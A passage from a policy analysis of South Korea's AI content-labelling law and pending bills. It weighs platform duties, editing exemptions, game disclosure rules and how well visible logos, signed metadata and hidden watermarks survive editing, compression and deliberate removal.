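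A duty to preserve existing marks avoids most of this guessing. But platforms would also have to preserve a false mark that somebody had added to a real recording, and the duty wouldn't label content that never had a mark. The duties that reach the most fakes also require the most guessing, a trade-off that supporters of platform regulation tend not to address.

Platforms may also delete too much. If a company can be fined for leaving an unlabelled deepfake online but faces no penalty for taking down a real video, deletion is the safer choice when in doubt. The 2024 bill is open to this objection because it mentions deletion and blocking, although the fine Asia Business Daily describes is for having no labelling method, not for each missed video. Requiring platforms to label doubtful videos and leave them online would do less damage, but a wrong label could still discredit genuine news footage.

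The dispute over the July amendment shows how these arguments may develop. CCIA, an American technology industry group, objected in *Proposed Amendments to Korea's Network Act to Control Content* (2025) that the changes would make large platforms police "vaguely defined" information as well as illegal content. Asia Business Daily's *Amended ICT Network Act Infringes on Freedom of Expression* (2026) reports that the Assembly's deliberations also brought warnings about the burden of punitive damages and possible trade friction with the United States. In August 2026 the House Judiciary Committee (2026), which was examining whether foreign laws lead companies to censor speech in the United States, wrote to the chairman of the Korean media regulator about the amendment.

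According to *It's Not Online Pre-Censorship* (Lee, 2026), the regulator's side answered that the amendment relies on voluntary regulation by the private sector, doesn't apply to public-interest reporting and leaves responsibility with the people who publish the content. Labelling is easier to defend against the complaint about vague definitions, because whether AI made a video is a question of fact and nobody needs to decide whether the video's message is true. A bill would still have to say how much AI editing makes a video "AI-generated".

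The politics of labelling also differ from those of the July amendment. *국힘, 개정 정보통신망법 총공세* (박윤호, 2026) reports that the People Power Party attacked the amendment as unconstitutional because the state would judge truth and hate speech, and that the party announced a constitutional complaint. Yet members of the same party sponsored several of the labelling bills, which suggests that a narrow labelling duty could win votes from both sides if it is kept separate from the fight over false information.

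It is harder to decide whether the rules should cover private messaging. Many people in Korea see videos in KakaoTalk groups, so exempting messaging would leave a large gap in the rules, but covering it raises the fear that companies will inspect private conversations. The regulator says the July amendment doesn't apply to private conversations. However, the 2024 labelling proposal covered KakaoTalk chats, and the June 2026 bill seems to affect messaging services too.

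A messaging company could show the sender a tick box, or stop its software from stripping metadata, without anyone reading the conversation. Searching chats for unlabelled AI content would be far more intrusive, and it wouldn't work on end-to-end encrypted messages unless the search ran on the user's own phone. A law could therefore require messaging services to preserve marks but exempt them from any duty to look for missing ones. Enforcement against foreign platforms is a separate question, since a Korean duty would have little effect if the regulator couldn't apply it to a company based abroad.

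### The government's review

The government is reviewing the AI Basic Act while these bills are pending. In late March 2026, two months after the act took effect, the science ministry set up a study group of about 50 people. It has three subgroups, for academics and legal specialists, industry, and civil society (이, 2026, *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수*). In September, a smaller team began turning the group's ideas into draft clauses, and it is also examining the main issues in the amendments lawmakers have filed.

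By mid-November the study group had held 49 meetings. 홍 reports that its proposal centres on changing the categories of people and companies that the act binds. A "distributor" category would fit such a change, but the ministry has not said it will propose one. The drafters have considered writing two or more versions of a clause where the subgroups disagree sharply, so the proposal may not settle whether the act should bind platforms.

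The ministry planned to present the proposal at a public hearing in December 2026. As of 5 December, there was no public report that it had taken place. The hearing would come at most two months before the earliest possible end of the grace period, so companies may have to prepare for fines under Article 31 while the ministry is proposing to change who must follow it.

A framework for AI legislation affects the form that any new duty might take. The National AI Strategy Committee, the government's coordinating body for AI policy, adopted it on 6 November to prevent overlapping and conflicting laws, according to Seoul Shinmun (2026), in *AI 입법 중복 막는다*. Proposals on labelling already overlap, as the Kim bill, Lee Sang-hwi's bill and Cho's bill would set three different penalties for much the same act of tampering.

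김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that lawmakers had filed 477 bills mentioning AI in the 29 months to 19 October, compared with 170 in the previous Assembly's four years. Under the framework, ministries should first try to amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law, or change the detailed rules under it, before proposing a new statute. This counts against Park's proposal if "separate law" means a new statute, but an amendment to the Network Act would fit the framework.

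The framework gives less support to new duties, since for businesses it favours clarifying existing standards over adding obligations. It allows quick legislation when AI misuse is actually endangering people's lives, safety or basic rights and existing laws are inadequate. Supporters of platform duties could argue that deepfakes meet this test. They would have a decent case for sexual deepfakes and fraud, but a weaker one for an unlabelled AI clip that harms nobody. The framework is a guide for ministries, and lawmakers can still file any bill.

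The media regulator is working on its own law to protect users of AI, even when the system is not "high-impact". In November it planned to gather opinions on the main issues late that month or in early December. It has not said whether the law would make platforms keep labels, though that would fit its existing role overseeing the Network Act. If it proposes a new statute, it will have to explain to the strategy committee why amending an existing one isn't enough. In June the regulator also launched a council of ten ministries and agencies on AI crime. Shin & Kim say the council coordinates prevention, blocking, investigation and help for victims.

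Over 80 percent of digital-industry bills from the past five years lapsed when the Assembly's term ended, according to *디지털산업 법안 평가하니 고작 26점* (변, 2026). A platform duty should have better odds because the president and members of both main parties support it, but two years of similar support have not yet produced one. The current Assembly sits until May 2028.

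## The case for a narrower labelling duty

While some lawmakers want to extend labelling to platforms, others think Article 31 already requires too much of operators. They complain that it may treat a touched-up photo like a wholly artificial one, and that it gives every business behind an AI service the same duty without specifying who should do what. Two bills from July 2026 address these complaints. Kim Woo-young of the governing Democratic Party wants to exempt minor editing. Ahn Cheol-soo of Kim Dai-sik's People Power Party wants developers and service providers to apply different marks.

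### When an edit becomes AI-generated content

A photographer might use an AI tool to even out the colours in a wedding portrait. Article 31(2) requires the tool's operator to label what generative AI produces, and it sets no minimum amount of AI involvement. The portrait is also hard to tell from reality because it is mostly a real photo, so a strict reading of Article 31(3) would require the operator to put a visible AI logo on it, just as on a fake photo of a minister taking cash. The operator could argue that a real photo with better colours isn't "artificial", but it would be relying on that argument for every picture it exports.

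Kim Woo-young said a uniform duty to label even simple corrections doesn't match how creators and companies work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Simple Editing Exempt from AI Labeling Obligation*. Kim accepted that AI-generated content needs transparency but warned against stifling "legitimate creation and service innovation that utilize AI as a tool".

Webtoon artists raised the same question when the act took effect. In *South Korea's New AI Law Raises Questions for Webtoon Creators, Platforms*, Wonhee Cho reported uncertainty over whether using AI for only part of a comic, such as the backgrounds or colouring, would trigger disclosure. Article 31 poses little risk to the artists themselves, because someone who draws with another company's AI tool is a user, and the duty to mark exports falls on the tool's operator. An artist may still get a coloured panel back with a mark in it.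 The mark can be hidden if nobody would mistake the drawing for reality, and Cho writes that this eased worries about spoiling the page.

Large companies object to the act's definition of generative AI, which depends on whether a system mimics the structure and features of its input data. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박동해, 2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a big-business lobby, fears this could cover systems that predict or recommend things by calculating a score. A bank might then have to label every credit score as AI-generated. This reading seems strained, since a credit score doesn't mimic the data behind it. Still, limiting the definition to AI whose purpose is to make things like text, pictures and video, as the federation proposes, would not weaken protection for viewers of deepfakes.

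The definition was one of 19 requests that the federation announced on 29 October 2026. The first request concerned AI tools that a company builds for its own staff. Article 31 already exempts purely internal use, but affiliates in a Korean business group are separate legal entities, and the federation wants the law to treat a tool they share as internal too.

### Kim Woo-young's exemption

Kim Woo-young and 16 other lawmakers introduced their bill on 8 July 2026. It would exempt an operator from labelling output if the AI only helped with standard editing, or if it didn't substantially change the data a user supplied or its meaning. *생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화* (박수형, 2026) lists background generation, colour correction and tidying up a picture among the uses that prompted the bill.

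The wording is very close to Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, but the EU exemption applies only to the machine-readable marks that AI providers must add. The EU's separate duty to disclose deepfakes has no exemption for standard editing. 박수형 mentions both Korean labelling duties before describing Kim Woo-young's exemption, but does not make clear whether the exemption would cover realistic output under Article 31(3).

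The bill would also change the relief for artistic works. According to 박수형, operators would still have to give notice for a cultural product, in the minimum way necessary and without interfering with people's enjoyment of it, which is close to the relief in the current act. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions* (2026) overstates the change by grouping cultural products with editing tools as exempt.

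The bill's bigger change is to apply the relief to "cultural products", as defined in the Framework Act on the Promotion of Cultural Industries, instead of "artistic or creative" works. Films, games and webtoons would clearly qualify, and nobody would have to judge whether a clip was artistic enough.

But the culture law's definition is broad in some places and narrow in others. It includes works that merely entertain, and the law counts advertising among the cultural industries. The operator of a tool that makes fake doctor advertisements could therefore ask for the lighter notice, although the fair trade regulator's rules on virtual people would still apply to the advertiser. The definition also requires a product to create economic value, so an amateur's satirical video, which probably qualifies as a creative work today, might not be a cultural product.

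### A retouched photo and a replaced face

A generous exemption for editing could leave realistic fakes unlabelled. As reported, meeting either of the bill's two conditions is enough for the exemption, so an edit that completely changes a picture's meaning could still escape a label if it counts as standard editing. For example, many phones can remove a passer-by from a holiday photo in a few taps, and the same feature can remove an official from a photo of a meeting the official denies attending.

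The table applies the reported wording to five edits of real photos, assuming that the exemption covers realistic output.

| Edit | Standard editing? | Substantial change to the data or its meaning? | Label needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting the colours in a portrait | Yes | No | No |
| Removing a passer-by from a holiday photo | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |
| Removing an official from a photo of a meeting | Arguably | Yes | Unclear |
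| Moving a candidate from an office to a casino | Arguably | Yes | Unclear |
| Putting a politician's face on a person taking a bribe | Probably not | Yes | Probably |

The sponsors have the retouched portrait in mind, and the exemption handles it well. A label would give viewers almost no useful information and might even mislead them into thinking that the couple never posed for the picture.

The replaced face should still need a label, but this depends on the bill's reference to meaning. A face 200 pixels wide and 250 high takes up about 2.4 percent of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel video frame. If only the amount of changed data mattered, an operator could call the swap minor. To require a label, a court would have to read the condition as requiring that neither the data nor its meaning changes substantially.

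The meaning of "standard editing" could also expand over time. Some phones already replace a blinking face in a group photo with the same person's face from another shot. An operator might argue that replacing faces has become a normal editing feature, and the reported wording does not distinguish correcting a blink from faking an image of someone taking a bribe.

The casino picture is a harder case because the news reports include background generation among their examples of minor editing. A plain grey background behind a job applicant is harmless, but a new background can place somebody at a crime scene. The reports describe the example as part of the reasons for the bill, so the clause itself may not list background generation as exempt.

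Operators would also have to apply the test automatically, and their software can't reliably judge what a picture will mean to viewers. They would probably sort edits by feature, leaving colour correction unlabelled and marking anything that adds or removes a person. This might work in a photo editor with a separate button for each feature. It would be harder in a chatbot that takes every instruction through the same text box, so its operator might mark everything.

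The drafters could fix most of this by requiring both conditions, so that only standard edits that leave the meaning intact are exempt from labelling. They could also keep the exemption out of Article 31(3), as the EU does with deepfakes, but they would then have to specify that a colour-corrected photo isn't deepfake output.

### Who should apply which mark

Firms have asked the government many questions about labelling. By late September 2026, the ministry's help desk had received 212 online queries about transparency, 46 percent of its online total, 조 reported. These included questions about how to carry out the duties in Article 31. The next largest group, with 117 queries, was about whether a system counted as high-impact AI.

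One complaint was that hidden marks are hardly worth using because the operator must also give a notice. For an app with its own download page, the notice is one line of text, which doesn't seem much of a burden. The complaint is stronger from a developer that only supplies a model to other companies, because it has no page on which to show the notice.

The help desk's count shows that the ministry's guidelines left many firms with questions, but not that the duty is too broad. Almost every generative AI service has to deal with Article 31, while far fewer companies run high-impact systems, so the transparency rules would probably attract more questions even if both sets of rules were equally clear. One firm may also have asked several times. A breakdown of the questions, including how many the desk couldn't answer from the guidelines, would be much more informative.

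*South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a paper by Seungmin Helen Lee (2026) for the Stimson Center, an American think tank, cites a December 2025 Startup Alliance survey in which 98 percent of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply with the act. The survey has a similar limitation, because it covered the act as a whole and took place a month before the ministry released its guidelines. But it supports a concern about small firms, which face the same rules as large ones but lack compliance departments.

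Ahn's bill of 27 July 2026 is meant to reduce this burden by dividing the work. Ahn and ten other lawmakers want to amend Article 31(2) so that developers use machine-readable marks compatible with international technical standards, while companies that build services on the developers' models use marks that people can clearly recognise (Shin & Kim, 2026). The sponsors argue that the current law makes companies develop the same thing twice, leaves liability unclear in their contracts and exposes them to legal risk.

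A five-person start-up that offers a poster-making app built on a large developer's image model can't easily add a watermark inside the model, but it controls the screen its customers see. The developer can add the watermark but doesn't control that screen. It makes sense to give each company the task it can perform, and a lawyer told 조 that developers should do the marking because they have the technical means to add hidden watermarks.

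Industry groups support the idea. In comments on the draft enforcement decree, CCIA (2025) asked the ministry to set separate duties for companies that build AI systems and companies that put them into services. 박동해 reports that the Federation of Korean Industries made the same request this October.

Ahn's bill wouldn't ease the labelling duty for everyone, though. A service provider can currently use a hidden mark on unrealistic output if it also gives a notice, but the bill would apparently remove that option. A company that offers webtoon artists an AI colouring tool might have to put a visible mark on panels that can carry a hidden one today, unless a notice on the tool's screen were enough. The summary also doesn't cover companies that do both jobs, as OpenAI does when it runs an app on its own model. The natural reading is that they would need both marks.

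### Fitting these bills to the Kim bill

Ahn's bill and the Kim bill could work together fairly well. They amend different paragraphs, but Article 31(2) covers all output from generative AI, including realistic video. So Ahn's rule would stop a service provider from relying on a hidden mark alone, which the Kim bill seems to allow. The Kim bill would require the mark to be in the file, a requirement that is not in Ahn's summary.

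A combined law would still have to decide how the tampering ban applies to content with two marks. If someone crops the service provider's logo off a video but leaves the developer's hidden mark, software can still identify the video as AI-generated, but viewers see no warning. On its face, the Kim bill would punish the cropping even though the hidden mark remains.

Kim Woo-young's bill is harder to reconcile with the Kim bill. If its exemption covers Article 31(3), the photo with the missing official might need a watermark under the Kim bill but no label under Kim Woo-young's. Limiting the exemption to Article 31(2) would avoid this direct conflict.

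Even then, people could use exempt tools to remove watermarks. Suppose a user puts a watermarked deepfake through a colour-correction app. The app doesn't substantially change the video, so no new label is required, but saving the file again may damage the hidden mark. The user would then have an unmarked deepfake, even though the app complied with the labelling rules. A combined law could require exempt tools to preserve any existing mark, as far as the technology allows.

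None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026. Ahn's was under committee review in late September, and 조 described it as an attempt to separate the two roles. Ahn's party probably matters less than usual, since both People Power and Democratic members have proposed stricter as well as more flexible labelling.

### Games as a hard case

Kim Seong-won's bill to amend the games industry law would make developers disclose whether they used generative AI to make a game. The Korea Association of Game Industry told the Assembly that the AI Basic Act already covers labelling, and that a second duty would add costs and confuse firms about which standard and which ministry to follow. Inven Global reports that the culture ministry also warned of duplicate regulation.

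This objection overstates how much the two laws would overlap. A studio that draws its concept art with a commercial AI tool is probably only a user, as the Hwawoo lawyers explained in August, so Article 31 doesn't require it to disclose anything, but the games bill would. The two laws would overlap for a game that generates a character's lines during play.

The association's reading may reflect older advice. In May 2025 Shin & Kim reported the National Assembly Research Service's opinion that games using generative AI were likely to count as "AI products" under the act, which would probably make the companies offering them operators. The ministry's guidelines, released eight months later, class film studios that use AI tools as users. A game company is classed as an operator when players interact with AI or the game generates content in real time.

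The association's point about thresholds is stronger. The games bill does not specify how much AI use in the final product triggers disclosure, so a studio that generated one rock texture might have to give the same notice as a studio that generated all its art. If most studios use AI for something, players would soon learn little from the notice. The maximum surcharge of 1 billion won is about 33 times the largest fine under the AI Basic Act, and the Assembly's committee staff asked whether there was enough reason to punish game companies more heavily than others.

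The Korea Internet Corporations Association argued that the EU and California exclude creative content such as games or regulate it only lightly. This is broadly right. California's AI transparency law exempts services that offer only games, films or television not made by their users. The EU requires disclosure of deepfakes in creative works, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Neither example rules out a light notice in a Korean game.

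The most practical dispute is over screenshots. Jeong, the Hwawoo lawyer, called marking them nearly impossible because it would require tracing each AI-made object through a scene in real time. Stamping the same short line on every saved picture would be easy, but viewers would learn only that some part of the game may involve AI. 문 reports that Jeong prefers a general notice inside the game, which players would see but people who come across a clip elsewhere would not.

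Whether a clip needs a label depends on how real it looks. Nobody is likely to mistake a cartoon dragon for news, but people have passed off footage from Arma 3, a military simulation game, as real war footage. Article 31 wouldn't require a mark on those clips because the game's graphics don't come from generative AI. A labelling duty based on how images are made will cover many that don't deceive people and miss some that do.

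### Dropping the duty, or doing more

Some critics would go further than either July bill. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), a report from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, praises the act's support for industry but criticises its regulatory side. ITIF wants the Assembly to delete mandatory disclosure from Article 31, arguing that labels are technically fragile, vary between countries, and give people false confidence without addressing disinformation, intellectual property infringement or deepfakes. It instead recommends voluntary use of C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin, along with digital literacy programmes and separate rules for particular harms.

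Korea already has some of those separate rules. Lee notes that the country bans election deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote and punishes people who make sexual deepfakes. These laws deal with the worst cases more directly than a logo does. But they would do little for viewers of the fake shopping-centre fire, and a voluntary standard covers only companies that adopt it. ITIF's proposal makes most sense if labels fail in practice.

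Civil society groups have mostly complained that the act protects people too little. According to Lee, human rights lawyers say it doesn't protect individuals from AI impersonation or fraud, and South Korea's human rights commission warned that unclear wording in the decree would probably create loopholes. South Korea's main dispute over free expression has been about the July amendment on false information, not about AI labels.

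Combining the bills still raises a fair free-expression concern. Suppose an amateur makes a realistic AI video mocking a minister and earns nothing from it. If the video isn't a "cultural product", the video generator would have to keep its logo on screen throughout, and the Kim bill would bar the amateur from removing it. A clause exempting satire and other non-commercial work would solve this without covering the fake fire.

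## Whether marks survive editing and reposting

The Kim bill relies on a mark staying in a file while people edit, download and repost it. How often it does depends on the kind of mark. The bill requires a visible or hidden watermark, so metadata alone probably wouldn't satisfy it, although Korean guidance accepts metadata for unrealistic output. AI companies often combine metadata with hidden watermarks because the two fail in different ways.

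### How each kind of mark works

A screenshot of a picture preserves its visible logo, but the logo is easy to crop off or paint over. Even novices can remove visible marks, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026). A logo across the middle of the picture would be harder to remove, but few people would want a picture marked that way. A spoken notice at the start of a recording is just as easy to lose, because a clip taken from later in the recording won't include it.

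Signed metadata usually follows C2PA, the standard that ITIF recommends. When an AI service exports a picture, its software calculates a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes. The software puts the hash in a record with details such as the tool and date, then signs the record with a secret key. Other software can check who signed the record and whether the picture still matches the hash. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file.

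The signature reveals changes, but it can't stop anyone from deleting the signed record. A screenshot is a new file without the original metadata, and some social networks strip metadata from all uploads. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists format changes and resizing as other ways the record can be lost or broken. Most files online never had such a record, so a missing one doesn't look suspicious.

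A hidden watermark can help recover a lost record. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials*, the watermark holds a short identifier that software uses to look up the full record on a server. If a platform has compressed the picture, the hash will no longer match, so the record can't prove that this copy is unaltered. That matters less for Korean labelling, because viewers mainly need to know that AI made the picture.

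*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the hidden watermark that Google DeepMind built for Google's AI-made images. One neural network, the encoder, adds a faint pattern to a finished picture, and another, the decoder, checks for it. The developers train the two together and alter the marked pictures before they reach the decoder, so the encoder learns patterns that the decoder can still detect after a crop or a filter.

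Compression is a particular problem for invisible watermarks because it makes files smaller by discarding detail that people don't notice, and these watermarks consist of such detail.

| Handling | Visible logo | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Lost if outside the part kept | Lost, or no longer matches the picture | Depends heavily on the system |
| Screenshot | Stays if in the frame | Lost | Often survives |
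| Compression | Stays, perhaps blurred | Lost, or no longer matches | Usually survives in images; less reliable in audio |
| Re-encoding in another format | Stays | Often lost | Depends on the format and the system |

An editing program that supports C2PA can avoid some of these losses by adding a new signed entry for each change. That only helps if every other program and platform that handles the file does the same.

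### The arithmetic of a hidden mark

Suppose a hidden mark consists of 48 bits, each a 0 or a 1. The decoder reads 48 bits from every file it checks, marked or not, and compares them with the expected pattern. In an unmarked file, each bit has a 50 percent chance of matching, so about 24 will match. The operator has to decide how many matches are enough to call a file marked.

With a threshold of 41, the chance that an unmarked file passes is the number of patterns with at least 41 matches, divided by the number of all possible patterns:

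[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2^48 = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 0.00000031

Here C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose which 41 of the 48 bits match. The result is about 3.1 in 10 million, or 310 false alarms per billion unmarked files.

Editing damages the mark by flipping some of its bits, and with this threshold the decoder can tolerate up to seven flips. If an edit flips each bit independently with a probability of 10 percent, it flips 4.8 bits on average, and the decoder finds the mark about 90 percent of the time. At 20 percent, it flips 9.6 bits on average, and the decoder finds the mark only about 23 percent of the time.

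The operator can lower the threshold to catch more damaged marks, but then more unmarked files pass too.

| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked files | Mark found, 10% of bits flipped | Mark found, 20% of bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 of 48 | Fewer than 1 | 47% | 2.5% |
| 41 of 48 | About 310 | 90% | 23% |
| 36 of 48 | About 360,000 | 99.9% | 85% |

The false-positive rate in the bottom row would be acceptable to a researcher examining one suspicious video, but not to a platform checking a billion uploads, which would put an AI label on about 360,000 genuine files.

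A longer mark eases this trade-off. With 96 bits and a threshold of 73, the false-alarm rate is slightly lower than in the middle row, and the decoder finds the mark about 86 percent of the time even when editing flips a fifth of the bits. But this assumes that each bit is as likely to survive editing as before. More bits have to share the same picture, so each one becomes weaker unless the developer makes the pattern more visible. *VideoMark* (2025) reports that putting 512 bits in each video frame made its mark less robust to strong blurring, resizing and H.264, a common form of video compression.

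The formula is also only approximate for real marks. Gowal and colleagues note that the bits a decoder reads from unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coin flips, so the true false-alarm rate can differ from the calculated one. They recommend setting the threshold by running the decoder on a held-out set of real examples. Edits also don't damage each bit independently, since one crop can wipe out many bits at once.

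### Images

The best published results are for images. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of Google's system for outside partners, on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 common edits, such as cropping, rotation, compression, colour filters and added text. With the threshold set to falsely flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000, the decoder found the mark in 99.98 percent of cases, compared with 66 to 91 percent for seven rival systems. With every edit at its harshest setting, SynthID-O's rate was 99.72 percent.

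StegaStamp, one of the rival systems, detected every mark after the testers added noise to the picture, but only about a quarter after spatial changes such as cropping and rotation. A company could truthfully advertise such a system as robust by citing only the noise test. StegaStamp's marks were also the most visible of those tested.

Google was testing its own product. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, the decoder would wrongly flag a million of every billion unmarked files. A platform would therefore need a much stricter threshold, and the decoder would then probably miss more marks than it did in the test.

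Independent tests are much smaller. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, marked five AI-generated images with Meta's PixelSeal, then made two edited versions of each, one compressed and one with added noise. The decoder found the mark in all ten edited versions. But they used a lenient threshold, counting a mark as found if 57.8 percent of its 256 bits matched, which allows almost one false alarm per 100 unmarked images. Reducing false alarms to about three in 10 million would require a threshold of about 66 percent, which two of the ten edited images would miss.

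*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a check of 400 images from X for the SynthID mark that OpenAI has started adding to its pictures. The check found the mark in 36 AI-made images and in none of the genuine ones, so at least some marks survive posting on a large platform. These results don't give a survival rate, because OpenAI was still introducing the mark and most of the AI-made images apparently never had one. The lack of false alarms is reassuring, but a sample this small could easily miss a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000.

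AI editing damages hidden marks more than cropping or compression does. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) tested three kinds of watermark that all survived compression and blurring. After edits with FLUX.1 Kontext, a program that edits pictures from written instructions, the decoders found only 16 to 24 percent of the marks in pictures of bedrooms and 34 to 42 percent in pictures of churches. They found 61 to 75 percent in a general photo collection, where the instructions included lighting changes and small additions. With a different editor, DiffusionCLIP, at least 95 percent of the marks survived.

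This happens because the editor generates a new version of the whole picture, not just the part the user wants changed. The new version need not include a faint pattern that contributes nothing to how the picture looks, so someone who only asks for different curtains may erase the watermark without knowing it was there. A company that offers the editor as a service in Korea must mark the new version itself under Article 31, which would partly solve the problem unless Kim Woo-young's exemption applied.

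### Video

A video watermark has to survive the same edits as an image watermark, as well as changes to the video's timing. Platforms convert videos to other frame rates, and users trim them or speed them up. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) reports that older methods designed for single images performed poorly when testers averaged neighbouring frames or shifted their timing. The decoders read 50 to 70 percent of the bits correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The paper's own system, VidMark, spreads the mark across many frames, and its marks survived far better.

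Some systems also survive cropping better than others. *Video Seal* (2024), a paper from Meta, compares six methods. Resizing did almost no harm to any of them. After the milder of two crops, Meta's decoder still read 97 percent of the bits correctly, while the figure for Adobe's TrustMark dropped to 55 percent. After the harsher crop, Meta's figure fell to 80 percent. At that level of damage, the 48-bit mark above usually fails and the 96-bit mark usually survives.

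None of the six marks survived a 90-degree rotation, which happens when somebody saves a phone video sideways. Checking software can work around this by trying all four orientations, but each extra try gives an unmarked file another chance to be mistaken for a marked one, so the operator would need a slightly higher detection threshold.

In a small test by Nemecek and colleagues, Meta's VideoSeal decoder found the mark in nine of ten altered clips: all five with a changed playback speed and four of the five with added noise. This is encouraging for the shopping-centre fire video, which lost its logo when the friend cropped it. If the operator had also used a good hidden mark, software could probably still identify the video after the cropping and the platform's compression.

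### Audio

Audio marks do much worse. Nemecek and colleagues tested AudioSeal, another Meta system, on five AI-generated sound clips. The decoder found the mark in all five original clips but in only one of the ten altered versions. It failed every time the playback speed was changed, which people often do to voice messages and podcast clips without trying to hide anything. *SoK* (2025), a broader study, classified 22 audio watermarking schemes and found that none of those tested could withstand every distortion applied.

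Newer compression methods make it harder for audio watermarks to survive. An ordinary format such as MP3 keeps a simplified version of the original sound. A neural codec, which uses AI to compress audio, turns the sound into a compact code and then builds a new recording from it. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) calls this more destructive than filtering or ordinary compression, because the code may not include the watermark. The mark can therefore be lost even though listeners hear the same voice and words.

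Chernin and Fetaya (2026) note in *CRAW* that companies already use neural codecs and noise removal in routine storage and transmission. A cloned voice could therefore lose its watermark before it reaches the person it is meant to fool, even if the sender does nothing to remove it.

Researchers are making progress on this engineering problem. Chernin and Fetaya trained their system on such distortions and added an error-correcting code so the decoder can repair some misread bits. They report better robustness than earlier methods with similar sound quality. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that training with two codecs, Mimi and SNAC, gave promising protection even against codecs not used in training. Both papers came out this autumn, so most marked audio now in circulation probably lacks this protection.

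The Kim bill would impose the same duty on sound, images and video, but a hidden mark that is good enough for a photo may be close to useless for a voice recording.

### Deliberate removal

All these tests concern edits that people make for ordinary reasons. Someone who wants to remove a mark can choose the edit that damages it most and accept a slightly worse picture. Young and colleagues cite research in which attackers removed hidden marks from images and audio almost perfectly with little loss of quality. They expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and stored fingerprints.

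*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested four watermarking methods on the output of three video generators, against both removal and forgery, and found significant vulnerabilities. For images, Gowal and colleagues at Google call perfect security impossible and say they tried to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they could.

Removing a hidden mark still takes more skill than cropping off a logo. The built-in editing tools in the removal guides that Digital Today described wouldn't reliably remove a good hidden mark. But this advantage could shrink quickly, because once a skilled person packages a removal method as an app, others need only download it. According to press reports that Young and colleagues cite, tools for removing the visible logo from videos made with OpenAI's Sora 2 were widespread online by October 2025.

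Viewers, journalists and platforms need public detection tools to read hidden marks, but attackers can use the same tools to learn how a mark works. Young and colleagues therefore recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before a company makes its detector public. Operators would have to accept some of this risk if the Kim bill ended up requiring a public detector for hidden marks.

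### False marks on genuine footage

Copying a visible AI logo onto genuine footage takes very little skill. Hidden marks are harder to fake, but Young and colleagues say they can be transferred from one file to another, especially with the help of AI. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* describes a defence in which the picture is compared with a stored fingerprint of the file that the mark belongs to. If a mark from an AI cartoon turns up in a photo of a protest, the photo won't match the cartoon's fingerprint. The operator would have to keep a fingerprint of everything it generates, which costs money and may worry users who want to keep their pictures private.

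False logos may also fool detection software. Some programs are meant to recognise AI video from flaws in the footage, but they may rely partly on the logos that commercial generators add. To test this, Wang, Liu and Sun (2025), in *RobustSora*, assembled 6,500 videos, including AI videos without their logos and genuine videos with fake ones. A platform that used such a program could flag real news footage because somebody had pasted a logo on it.

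Nobody can alter signed metadata without breaking the signature, but a person with a valid signing certificate can sign a false statement. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes pictures with a hidden AI watermark and signed metadata attributing them to human editing. A checker that looked only at the metadata would accept the claim of human editing, while one that looked only at the watermark would flag the picture as AI-made.

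The most troublesome case is an accurate mark that misleads viewers. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo, producing a file that correctly records the use of AI. A simple checker might then report the whole photo as AI-generated. The attacker hasn't damaged, forged or altered any mark, so the Kim bill's tampering ban apparently wouldn't apply. Article 31 could even require the tool's operator to add the misleading mark, as with the retouched wedding portrait. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original where possible, but this requires detailed metadata that screenshots and uploads often destroy.

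### Models that people run themselves

A labelling duty works best when people use AI through a company's website or app, because the company can mark every file before handing it over. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it on their own computer. SynthID and similar systems add the mark after the model has made the picture, so the person running the model can skip that step.

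The developer can instead build the watermark into the generation process. This makes the mark harder to avoid, but a skilled user with the weights can still avoid it by changing the model itself. Gowal and colleagues say that removal is particularly easy when a company publishes its watermarking models. Young and colleagues expect people to make more and more content offline on their own devices, where marking methods are hard to secure.

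This limits what any version of Article 31 can do. The law could require a Korean company to release its open-weight model with watermarking switched on, but it couldn't keep it on in downloaded copies. Neither the labelling duty nor the tampering ban would apply to someone who makes an unmarked file at home, and the duty would be very hard to enforce against an anonymous developer abroad.

From January 2027, according to Young and colleagues, California will bar platforms that host generative AI systems from knowingly offering one that doesn't add marks that are very hard to remove. This could stop casual users from finding an unmarked generator on a popular site, though determined users could look elsewhere. Neither Shin & Kim nor Jung describes a similar duty in the Kim bill.

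### The case for an imperfect mark

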